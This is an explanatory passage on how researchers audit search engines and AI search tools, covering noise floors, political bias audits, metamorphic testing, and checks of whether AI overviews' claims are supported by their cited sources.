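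Grossman and colleagues provide a recent noise floor for Google's ordinary results. They ran 100 varied queries in pairs, changing the device, the city or both:

| What differed between the two searches | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (twins) | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| City (Newark or Austin) | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Device (phone or desktop) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| City and device | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An auditor who compared Newark with Austin without using twins would see a Jaccard coefficient of 0.76 and might report strong personalisation by location, although nearly all of that difference is noise. Cosmetic edits to the query changed the results more than the city did. RBO averaged 0.74 when the researchers added or removed a question mark, a contraction or an abbreviation in another 200 queries.

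The effect of location depends heavily on the query. On the day of a primary election in Virginia, Mustafaraj and colleagues ran 40 short queries from one computer there and one in Massachusetts. Eight queries gave identical results in both places, while nine, including "voting locations" and "sample ballot", had Jaccard coefficients below 0.3. They ran no twins, but the local news and government links in those nine queries' results suggest location was the main cause of the differences.

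Noise floors also vary between audits. In a pilot for the 2013 study, twin browsers had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.998, far above the 0.78 that Grossman and colleagues found recently. Some of the difference may come from method, since Grossman and colleagues used SerpAPI, a commercial service that runs Google searches on request. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise floor in each audit rather than take it from an earlier paper.

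### Bias in the ranking, the pages and the query

Makhortykh and colleagues found that about half of the news sources in their results leaned left, whichever set of queries they used, and that between 15% and 35% leaned right. Most of the outlets that came up often, such as CNN and the *New York Times*, count as left-leaning in the database the researchers used, so a ranking that ignored politics might produce similar figures. The findings therefore don't show that Google or Bing favours the left.

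Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separated the bias of Twitter's search ranking from the bias of the tweets being ranked. They chose 25 queries about the 2016 US presidential primary debates and collected all the tweets containing them from Twitter's live data feed. The average political lean of those tweets was the input bias. The average lean of the tweets that Twitter's search showed was the output bias, and the difference was the ranking's contribution. Suppose that −1 means wholly Republican and +1 wholly Democratic. If the matching tweets average +0.3 and the search results +0.5, the ranking has added 0.2. The choice of query affects the input bias, because a hashtag popular with Democrats will bring in mostly Democratic tweets.

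Nobody outside the company can collect every web page that matches a query, so auditors need some other baseline. Another search engine is a poor baseline because a difference between two engines doesn't show which of them, if either, is biased. In a test by Grossman and colleagues, the average rank-biased overlap (RBO) between Google's results and Bing's was only 0.14. The main alternatives are polls, past election results and news coverage.

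### A search audit from start to finish

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used all three to test whether search engines mention some political groups more than the groups' support and press coverage would predict. Their audit covered the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the week before that November's US presidential election. They also tested two AI chatbots.

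For Europe, the researchers wrote six search queries that named no party or politician, including "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for european elections 2024?". They ran these in English and in the local language from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. In each country, they sent the same query at the same moment from five home internet connections to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo, with a fresh browser each time. This produced 1,455 first pages of results.

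A language model then picked out the parties and politicians named in each headline and web address, and people checked the whole European list. The researchers used a survey of political scientists to sort the parties into five groups, from radical left to radical right. They compared each group's share of mentions with its share in polls, its seats after the 2019 election, and its share of about 21,500 news items from the two months before the vote.

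On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its 2019 result and 17 above its share of news coverage. The other three engines showed the same pattern. Identical browsers gave very similar results, so the researchers averaged them and treated each query as one observation. Where they had fewer than 30 queries, they tested for bias by randomly flipping the sign of each query's deviation from the benchmark. They did this 9,999 times and counted how often the average was as large as the real one.

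The news comparison is the most informative of the three, because search engines link to news and the European press already gave the radical right a lot of attention. But the news items cover two months and the searches only one week, so a late surge in coverage would look like bias in the engines. The finding is also based on a minority of results, since most links led to general election sites. On Bing, only 7% of the European results named a party or politician. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, as they acknowledge, so the audit doesn't show what voters using their own words would have seen.

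For the US, the two parties were mentioned about equally often, so the researchers also looked at which issues came up in searches for the most important ones. On Google, 83% of the issues mentioned were ones that surveys had found mattered more to Republican voters. Leaving out the economy reduced this to 62%. The other engines were more balanced. Makhortykh and colleagues, who audited Google before the same election, had found mostly left-leaning sources. Both findings can be true, because an article about immigration in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left-leaning in their audit and as a Republican issue in the other.

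Damião and colleagues couldn't tell from outside why the radical right came up so often. Its pages may attract more clicks or more searches, or its parties may be better at getting their pages ranked highly. The researchers also couldn't rule out deliberate changes to the ranking.

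## Metamorphic tests for cases where no correct answer is known

Damião and colleagues could compare search results with election polls, but most queries have no similar benchmark. Nobody can list every page that Google ought to return for "toddler fever", because outsiders don't know what is in its index and people disagree about which pages are relevant. An auditor who gets 59 results therefore can't tell whether that number is correct. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct.

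Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a program's outputs against each other. For example, a program that calculates sines might give 0.824 for 55.5 degrees. A tester without a table of sines can't tell whether that is right. But adding 360 degrees to an angle never changes its sine, so the program should give the same answer for 415.5 degrees. If it gives 0.818, it has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know which answer is wrong.

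### Writing the rule

The first input is the source input and the one made from it is the follow-up input. If f is the system, x the source input and y the follow-up, a metamorphic relation has this form:

if r_in(x, y) holds, then r_out(f(x), f(y)) must hold

Here r_in is the relation between the inputs and r_out is the relation required between the outputs. In the sine example, r_in is "y equals x plus 360" and r_out is "the two answers are equal". This two-input version comes from *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing decision-making software. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition that allows any number of inputs, and follow-up inputs may also depend on the source input's output. Search audits often need the general definition because the auditor builds the second query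 around a page from the first set of results.

The simplest relation for a search engine is the subset rule. If every page that satisfies query B also satisfies query A, then:

count(B) ≤ count(A)

Adding a word to a query makes the query stricter, so the search should never return more results. In *Automated functional testing of online search services*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012) searched Google for "leakless dearer" and got about 59 results. When they added "negative", they got about 169.

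The researchers repeated the two searches simultaneously, in case Google had updated its index between them, and got the same anomaly. The number on the first page of results is only an estimate, so they also checked the last page of each list, where the totals were 58 for the two-word query and 165 for the other. Of the 165 pages, 119 were missing from the shorter list. According to Google's help page, the search engine returned only pages containing all the search terms, so those 119 pages should also have matched the two-word query.

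In 200 tests per engine that started from a single dictionary word, adding a second word never raised the result count on Google or Yahoo, but raised it in 1.5% of tests on Live Search, Microsoft's engine before Bing. Excluding a word should also never raise the count, but it did in 4.5% of tests on Google and Yahoo and 37.5% on Live Search. Google's rate rose to 15.5% when the words came from lists of popular searches. An auditor who tested only one operator or one kind of word would have formed a very different opinion of each engine.

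The same study used a metamorphic relation to test ranking. The top 20 web pages in an ordinary search should be the same 20 that the engine returns when the user asks for web pages only. On average, Yahoo's two lists shared 99% of their pages, Live Search's 87% and Google's 78%. For plain text files, Google's figure was 41%, and for the word "tumefied" its two lists of 20 text files shared one file.

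### Seven relations and 50 million queries

In *On automatic testing of web search engines* (2015), a master's thesis supervised by Zhou, Xiang devised seven relations and tested them on Google, Bing, Baidu and the Chinese version of Bing. The tests used more than 50 million queries over nine months. Xiang, Zhou and T. Y. Chen published the work as *Metamorphic Testing for Software Quality Assessment* (2016).

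| Xiang's name | Source query | Follow-up query | What should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPSite | A rare phrase in quotation marks | The phrase, restricted to one result's top-level domain (such as .com) | That result still appears |
| MPTitle | A rare phrase in quotation marks | The phrase plus one result's title | That result still appears |
| MPReverseJD | Two to four names | The names in reverse order | The results largely overlap |
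| Universal SwapJD | Two words | The words swapped | The top 50 largely overlap |
| SwapJD with Domain | Two words, restricted to .com, .edu, .mil or .lc | The words swapped, same domain | The top 50 largely overlap |
| Top1Absent | One dictionary word | The word, restricted to the first result's domain | The first result stays in the top 50 |
| Top5Absent | One dictionary word | The same for each of the first five results | Each stays in the top 50 |

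The first three relations use source queries with fewer than 20 results, so that a program can check every result. To find such a query, the program picked random words from a dictionary and added more until the query returned few enough results. Xiang signed out of all accounts, turned off the filters for adult content and near-duplicates, and removed the adverts.

One of the phrases was "tempted peaceably", for which Google returned eight pages. Each page gave one follow-up query, made by adding the page's own domain, so there were eight follow-ups. The first page had a .com address, but it disappeared when the search was restricted to .com. The other seven pages stayed, so the failure rate was 1/8 = 0.125. (The eight follow-ups come from one source query, so they are no more independent than videos watched by one account.)

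The Jaccard coefficient measures the overlap between the results for the original and reversed names. Baidu returned two pages for the drug names "Becampicillin", "Aspirin" and "Flecainide", and 28 pages when Xiang reversed the order. The 28 included both of the original pages, so the coefficient was 2/28 = 0.07. If the other 26 pages contained all three names, the first search had missed them.

About 7.6 million pairs of queries went into the comparison for the domain test, and about as many for the title test. The average hourly rates at which results went missing were:

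| Engine | Domain test, English | Domain test, Chinese | Title test, English | Title test, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.6% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| Bing | 4.9% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| Chinese Bing | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| Baidu | 15.4% | 5.2% | 16.5% | 2.3% |

These figures date from around 2014 and are weak evidence about the same engines today. No engine was best overall. Google lost the fewest pages in the English domain test but more than three times as many as Bing in the English title test. Baidu did far worse in English than in Chinese in both tests. Xiang suggests that each engine's designers had concentrated on its main language, or that the engine had learned more from users who searched in that language.

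The results of the ranking tests also varied. When a search was restricted to the first result's domain, that result was missing from the top 50 in 0.7% of Google's tests and 3.4% of Bing's. One of the pages missing from Bing's results was the home page of the restaurant chain Chili's. When Xiang swapped two words in a query, Google's top-50 lists before and after the swap had an average overlap of 0.91, while the other three engines scored between 0.52 and 0.54. In January 2014, Bing found 25 pages for "Seoul traffic" and none for "traffic Seoul". Six weeks later it reported about three million for each, and the two top-50 lists shared 36 pages.

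The word-order scores are harder to interpret than the missing pages because Xiang ran no twin probes. An engine whose results vary a lot between identical searches would have scored badly even if it ignored word order.

Xiang also looked for signs that advertising distorted the results. On Bing, hours with more adverts per query had more failures in the domain test but better scores in the word-order test. On Baidu, more adverts went with worse word-order scores but fewer dropped top results. Xiang found no obvious evidence that the engines manipulated results for commercial reasons.

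### Sorting by price on 65 sites

In *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied one relation to 65 large commercial sites, including retailers, pharmacies, and car and property sites. The relation is that if a shopper sorts the same search by price from low to high and then from high to low, the second list should be the exact reverse of the first.

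Only five sites passed. The failures ranged from serious to trivial, and some sites failed in several ways:

- On five sites, the number of results changed with the sort order.
- Seventeen sites cut off long lists. Walmart reported 223,534 results for "women" but displayed only 1,000, so a shopper could see the cheapest 1,000 or the dearest 1,000 but not the 221,534 in between.
- Sixteen sites kept some items at the top or bottom whatever their price, such as promoted or out-of-stock products.
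- Nineteen sites put items with different prices in inconsistent positions.
- Fifty-nine sites listed items with the same price in the same order both times instead of reversing them.

The figure of five depends almost entirely on the last item, the requirement to reverse ties. Without it, 27 of the 65 sites would have passed. A site that breaks ties by a fixed rule will fail the test, though few shoppers would call that an error. The researchers accept that it was probably a design decision, but argue that it still matters to sellers, because a product that always comes last among those at $10 is more likely to be cut from a long list whether prices are sorted up or down.

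The most striking mismatch was on Amazon, where a search for "women dress" gave 160 "most relevant" results when sorted from low to high and 851,077 when sorted from high to low. To check whether a database update between the two searches had caused the difference, the researchers alternated the sort orders until they had run each ten times. Every low-to-high search gave 160 results and every high-to-low search gave 851,077. An update would have changed the count and left it changed, but the count switched back and forth with the sort order. The researchers got similar results on other days, so a stored copy of an old page was also an unlikely cause. They couldn't determine the cause from outside, though Amazon may have used different search methods for the two orders.

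Sometimes the test reveals how a site works. Amazon listed one percolator at $7.99 when results were sorted by price from low to high, and at $19.98 when they were sorted from high to low. The listing covered several sizes, and Amazon used the cheapest size for the first order and the most expensive for the second.

The researchers also asked 36 postgraduate students on a software engineering course to find the cheapest and most expensive used BMW 3 Series near a given postcode on the site CarsDirect. All 36 got it wrong. Most sorted by price in each direction and took the first car in each list, which gave them $2,495 and $38,995. The correct prices were $1,995 and $51,175. After the researchers taught them to compare both ends of both lists, or to search again for anything cheaper than the cheapest car they had found, all of them improved their answers. There was no comparison group, so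 some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

Each test used only one pair of searches per site, so a pass means the site handled one query correctly. The percentages describe these 65 sites on the days of the test.

### Finding relations for other systems

An auditor testing a new system has to find relations that suit it. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (Tu and Lee, 2025) lists seven general patterns from earlier research. One is the subset rule. Another is that the results for each value of an attribute should together make up the results for the whole search, so searching a shop for shoes in each colour should return every shoe it sells. A third is that searches for two different values should have no results in common.

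Tu and Lee also propose finding relations by working backwards from search results. The tester sends a batch of queries, and a program looks for these patterns among the results. The tester then decides whether there is a reason for each pattern, because it might also come from an error that the system makes every time. If the results for "funny dogs" all appear under "dogs", and those for "funny cats" under "cats", the tester can infer a rule and try it on "funny pandas" and "pandas".

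Some plausible rules don't work on a web search engine. Tu and Lee suggest that the results for "all universities in Taiwan" should appear among those for "all universities in Asia". That is reasonable for a database that returns every match, but an engine that shows ten links at a time would break the rule even if its results were good.

### Recommenders and language models

Nobody can say which five films a system should recommend to a person, so recommenders have the oracle problem too. A metamorphic test changes the user's profile in a way that shouldn't matter and checks whether the recommendations stay the same.

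In *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024) ran metamorphic tests on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. They gave it a real user's ratings of 20 films and asked for five recommendations. They then changed the prompt in four ways: they doubled the ratings and the scale, so that 2 out of 5 became 4 out of 10; added one to both; put stray spaces inside words; and inserted irrelevant words such as "banana".

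| Change to the prompt | Kendall's tau | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical prompt) | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Ratings doubled | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Ratings shifted by one | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Stray spaces | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The first row is the noise floor, and all four changes lowered the scores well below it. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) fell less than tau when the ratings changed, which suggests the films at the top of the list were more stable than those lower down.

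The relation that doubles the ratings has a flaw. In its example prompt, the lowest possible rating became 2 out of 10, but the prompt still gave 1 as the lowest, so a film with the worst possible rating looked slightly better to the model than before. The prompt for the shifted ratings correctly gave 2 as the lowest, and the scores fell by almost the same amount, so the flaw probably explains little of the result.

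Reordering a user's history is another possible test, but whether it is fair depends on the system. If a language model receives 20 films as an undated list, their order should not affect its output. A video feed can reasonably take order into account, because what someone watched this morning is a better guide to their current interests than what they watched last year. If an auditor reverses the viewing history of a synthetic account and the feed changes, the feed may be working as intended. A safer test would swap two similar videos that the account watched one after the other.

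Some relations require the output to change in a particular direction. In a survey of 93 studies, Zheng and colleagues trace this idea to CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes both tests where the output should stay the same and tests where it should change in a known direction. RecList, an open-source toolkit, applied this kind of behavioural testing to recommenders. It can check, for example, that a shop recommends a cable to someone buying a television but not a television to someone buying a cable. Developers can run hundreds of such tests on their own model, whereas an outside auditor has to build each profile through the public service.

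The usual relation for chatbots is that paraphrased questions should get answers with the same meaning, and a program or a person judges whether they did. One tool in Zheng and colleagues' survey, LLMORPH, applies 36 relations across several language tasks and uses a language model to write the follow-up inputs. Another, MeTMaP, tests how an AI system retrieves documents before answering. It gives the retrieval software a sentence, a second with the same meaning and a third with similar wording but a different meaning, and the software often picks the third as the better match for the first. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) describes tests that alter the documents a system draws on and check whether its answers change accordingly. Both kinds of retrieval test need access to the retrieval software itself, so someone who can only type questions into Google cannot run them.

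In 34 of the 93 studies, language models helped with the testing. They read manuals or source code and proposed relations, wrote the programs that alter the inputs, or ran the whole cycle of testing and refinement. An auditor could give a model a search engine's help pages and ask what rules the results should obey. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to check each rule. The survey's introductory example replaces "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" and expects the same label from software that sorts sentences into positive, neutral and negative. The rule is sound for that task, but a film recommender that treated "good" and "excellent" as the same would be ignoring useful information.

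Generated rules can also be too weak. The Gimitest paper warns that many relations reveal few faults because they test trivial properties or allow too much variation before counting a violation.

### When the system varies at random

A system that gives different outputs for the same input will often break a strict rule. If two queries match the same number of pages but the engine's estimates vary randomly, the stricter query will appear to have more results about half the time. Language models' outputs also vary, and Zheng and colleagues note that this can persist even at settings meant to remove the randomness.

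One remedy is to make the rule more tolerant. In their 2012 study, Zhou and colleagues recorded the count on the first and last pages of results and reported a violation only if the lower count for the stricter query exceeded the higher count for the broader one. Another remedy is to grade deviations by size. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts them into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. The researchers want experts in the field to set the thresholds, with stricter ones where safety is at stake.

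A threshold chosen by judgement can be wrong for a particular system, so it is better to measure how often identical queries break the rule. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether rewording a request changes what an AI shopping assistant recommends. The auditor decides beforehand that two lists of five products disagree if they share fewer than three products. For each of 200 requests, the auditor then opens three fresh sessions at the same moment and sends the original wording in one, an exact copy in another and a paraphrase in the third.

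The copy disagrees with the original in 24 cases (12%), and the paraphrase disagrees in 50 (25%). Only the difference of 13 percentage points can be due to the wording, but a test without the copy would give a failure rate of 25%.

To check whether the 13-point difference could be due to chance, the auditor looks at the requests where only one of the two disagreed. In this example, both disagreed in 12 cases, so the paraphrase alone disagreed in 38 and the copy alone in 12. If wording made no difference, the paraphrase would be just another copy, and those 50 cases would split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 38 to 12 would then happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

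The auditor should use several paraphrases, since a single one may have changed the meaning by accident.

### What a violation means

A confirmed violation has at least three possible explanations: the system has a fault, its designers chose to make it work that way, or the tester expected something the designers never promised. The evidence of a fault is clearest when the system contradicts its documentation. Xiang reports a "failure" only when an engine departs from its own user manual, as when a search restricted to .com loses a .com page. Xiang calls any other violation an "anomaly", which the developers ought to investigate but which may have a good explanation.

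The distinction matters in the title test because the engine writes the titles shown in its results. A page can go missing because its title described it poorly, even if the retrieval works well. For the word-order test, Xiang's program paired each of 20 cities with each of 20 everyday nouns, on the assumption that swapping them would rarely change the meaning. But one pair was "Tokyo story", the title of a famous Japanese film, and an engine would be right to return the film for "Tokyo story" but not for "story Tokyo".

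Design choices are harder to rule out from outside. Google might have listed only pages above some threshold of relevance, and the extra word in "leakless dearer negative" might have lifted more pages over it. Zhou and colleagues thought this unlikely, because such a threshold should have caused many violations and they had found almost none. But their low rates came from tests that started with a one-word query, whereas this one started with two rare words, "leakless dearer", so the argument isn't conclusive. They also argue, reasonably, that Google should have told its users if there was such a threshold.

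In other cases the relation describes what a user would like the system to do. In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues describe a student who searches Google for "American inventors" in English and then in Chinese, expecting similar lists. Thomas Edison came first in the Chinese list but wasn't in the top five in the English one. The difference is useful to know about, but Google hadn't promised the same list in both languages, and Chinese readers may look up different inventors.

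Passing a metamorphic test doesn't prove that a system's answers are good. An engine that returned nothing for every query would never break the subset rule, and one that returned the same ten pages for everything would pass every word-order test. A chatbot could give the same dangerous dose of fever medicine in reply to twenty paraphrases of a question and pass every time. Relations that require the output to change catch some of these cases. A heavier child should never get a smaller dose than a lighter one of the same age, and searches for two different medicines shouldn't return identical pages. A chatbot that doubled every dose would still pass, so the auditor also needs a pharmacist to check a sample of the answers.

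## Auditing the answers that AI search tools write

A parent who types "toddler fever when to worry" into Google may now read an AI overview and stop there. Besides comparing lists of links, an auditor has to record whether an overview appeared, identify its claims, and check each one against the cited pages. The citations also affect which websites people notice, so the auditor may want to know which sites are cited and whether anyone opens the links.

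### Whether an answer appears

How often overviews appear depends heavily on the queries. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the searches trending in the US each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and ran them from fresh browsers in Virginia. Of 55,393 queries, 13.7% produced an overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 51.5% of the queries from their real users but only 8.1% of trending ones.

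The gap is widest for politics, where Xu and colleagues got overviews for 7.5% of queries and Grossman and colleagues for 93.8%. An auditor who used only one of these query lists might conclude that Google avoids writing overviews about politics, or that it writes them for nearly every political query. Google says it holds back overviews on rapidly evolving topics, which may explain why trending political searches produced so few.

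In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 long health questions, with a median length of 31 words (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Google returned an AI overview for 96.4% of them.

Auditors need twin probes, which run the same query twice, as much for AI-written answers as for ranked links. Grossman and colleagues found that AI overviews varied more between the two runs than ordinary results did.

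### Checking claims against their sources

Once the auditor has an answer, the check goes as follows:

1. Expand the answer fully and save it, with the position of every citation. Save the text of the cited pages at the same time, before they change.
2. Split the answer into claims. Each should state one fact and make sense alone, so "it" becomes "the fever".
3. Match each claim to the citations attached to it, and mark claims that have none as uncited.
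4. Read the cited pages and label the claim supported, contradicted, or unsupported if no cited page addresses it.
5. If a page won't open and the others don't support the claim, label it undetermined.

Some audits use finer labels. Xu and colleagues separated direct support from support in vaguer terms, and added a label for claims on which the cited pages disagree. They labelled the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon as contradicted, because the cited pages described a flyby.

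Two measures summarise the results:

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations ÷ all claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose the overview on toddler fever makes five claims and cites pages A to E:

| Claim | Citations | What the auditor finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature of 38°C or more is a fever | A, B, C | The same figure on all three | Supported |
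| Ring a doctor if the child has a stiff neck | A, D | The advice is on A but not D | Supported |
| The child can have six doses a day | D | A maximum of four | Contradicted |
| A lukewarm bath brings the fever down | E | Nothing about baths | Unsupported |
| Offer plenty of drinks | None | No page to check | Uncited |

Two of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 40%. Four of the seven citations support their claim, so citation precision is 57%. Leaving out the uncited claim would raise recall to 50%, so anyone comparing two audits should check which claims each auditor counted. A tool that attaches extra pages to every claim may improve its recall, but will lower its precision if many of those pages are irrelevant.

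*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) reports that an early study of AI search tools, by Liu, Zhang and Liang in 2023, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. Grossman and colleagues cite the corresponding result for precision, that 25% of citations failed to support their sentence.

### Using a language model as the labeller

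Xu and colleagues had 98,020 claims to check, too many to label by hand. Auditors with this much material usually have a language model label each claim using the text of the cited pages, and have people label a sample for comparison.

The simplest comparison is the share of labels on which the model and the people agree, but this can mislead. If 90% of claims are supported, a program that labels everything "supported" will agree with a careful person 90% of the time without finding a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

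κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. For the program that always answers "supported", chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a publicly available model built to check claims, and it agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. Chance agreement was about 51%, which gives a kappa of 0.61.

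Other models have done better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies that reported kappas between 0.59 and 0.88, with a median of 0.78. For comparison, the average kappa between two people was 0.80 in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where 27 of the 54 models tested reached the researchers' top tier for agreement with people. A good model can therefore do most of the labelling, but auditors should test it on their own material. In the healthcare review, one model's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it had to check.

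Models also differ in how strict they are. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello examined 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, and used three models to check whether the video's transcript, title or description supported each one. The models judged between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims unsupported, so an auditor who used only one model could have reported either figure as the error rate. The strictest, GPT-5.2, often faulted claims for overstating what was in the video, and it rejected 12 that one of the human labellers had accepted.

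If the errors go mostly in one direction, the auditor can correct for them. Suppose a model labels 50% of claims as supported. In the hand-labelled sample, it accepts 80% of the claims that are supported and 10% of those that aren't. If s is the true share of supported claims, then 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.5, so s is about 57%. Agnoli and colleagues needed a correction because HallOumi was too strict. In 16 of the 19 cases where it disagreed with people, they had labelled the claim as supported and HallOumi hadn't.

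The hand-labelled sample should include enough claims with rare labels. Xu and colleagues took 20 claims for each of their five labels, whereas a random sample of 100 would have contained about three contradicted claims. People agreed with the model on 98 of the 100. But they worked from the references that the model had matched to each claim, so they may have overlooked relevant passages that the model missed.

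The step that splits answers into separate claims also needs checking. In 100 overviews, the model that Xu and colleagues used for this step produced 1,379 claims, only 24 of them faulty, but missed another 273 facts. The audit therefore did not check roughly one fact in six against the sources.

### How often the sources support the answer

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of claims. Another 7.0% didn't appear in any of the pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with each other. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim was supported.

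The 11% of claims without support may be an overestimate, because the researchers didn't read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms. If those pages had supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, largely because weather forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers' program read them.

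Health was the best category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with support for 94.8% of claims. But Agnoli and colleagues, after correcting for HallOumi's errors, estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the health statements that had citations. Of all the statements they audited, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

Part of the difference comes from the method. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to each statement. A true sentence with the wrong link can therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI built to test chatbots, and many were long and complicated.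 Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

A claim can match its source and still be wrong, or be correct even if the cited page doesn't support it. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the overviews against checklists written by doctors. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. Some checklists listed a specific false or harmful claim to watch for, and 22.2% of the overviews graded against those checklists contained it. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements, so an auditor interested in both has to measure them separately.

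Without a doctor's checklist, an auditor can look for contradictions on the results page. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. An AI overview appeared for 84% of them, and a featured snippet (a passage Google copies from a single web page) appeared for 33%. When both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. As in a metamorphic test, the mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong.

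People did this labelling because earlier research had found only a moderate correlation between human and model judgements of search answers. They also found medical safeguards in just 11% of the overviews, but some questions about babies hardly need them, so that figure doesn't measure how often a necessary safeguard was missing. The researchers found no evidence that wording a query positively or negatively pushed the overview in the same direction.

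Results can also change within months. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. Dataconomy reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that didn't completely support them, and this was more common with Gemini 3, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*.

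Google replied that the study had "serious holes". According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect data and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is fair if someone uses the test to estimate how many wrong answers Google gives each day. It is weaker against the finding that accuracy and support moved in opposite directions, because Oumi applied the same benchmark to both versions. Oumi's labels are also open to question, because it checked the answers with its own model, HallOumi.

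### Which sites gain visibility

Overviews often cite different pages from those at the top of the ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results for the same questions. They favoured commercial health publishers such as WebMD over academic and government sites, and their sources scored lower on four of six measures of credibility.

Xu and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. The sites cited in overviews had an average news-credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. But the first page included many links to social media, often low down. The top three links averaged 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.74 for overviews on the same queries. So whether overviews cite better sources than ordinary search depends on how far down the page users read.

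The pages that AI search tools cite may also be written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools, which cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these pages and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% of them. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

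Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written. The researchers didn't check whether the pages' contents were true, so this figure doesn't measure how many were unreliable.

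Language and search engine also affect which sites get cited. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English queries into Chinese and ran both versions on Google and Baidu from Milan in June and July 2026. Google showed an AI overview for 97% of the English queries and 98% of the Chinese ones. Baidu showed one for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, too few to include in the comparison of sources.

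The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the citations were. It is 0 if every site is cited equally often and close to 1 if a few sites get almost all the citations. Baidu scored 0.90 in Chinese, while Google scored 0.50 in Chinese and 0.46 in English. Baidu's own encyclopedia and question-and-answer site were among the sources it cited most. One site accounted for 27% of Baidu's citations, while no site accounted for more than 7% of Google's.

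For Chinese queries, Baidu and Google cited almost entirely different sites, with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.03. Their answers were fairly similar in meaning, with median similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.81 out of 1. However, similar answers can share the same mistake, and the measure covered only the beginning of longer answers. The researchers ran each query once per setting, so they had no baseline for how much results vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Baidu's heavy use of its own sites.

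### Whether users look further

Users could catch some of these errors by opening the cited pages, but Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that they rarely do. The Pew Research Center researchers recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults through March 2025. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an overview.

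Users clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for query length and form and each person's habits.

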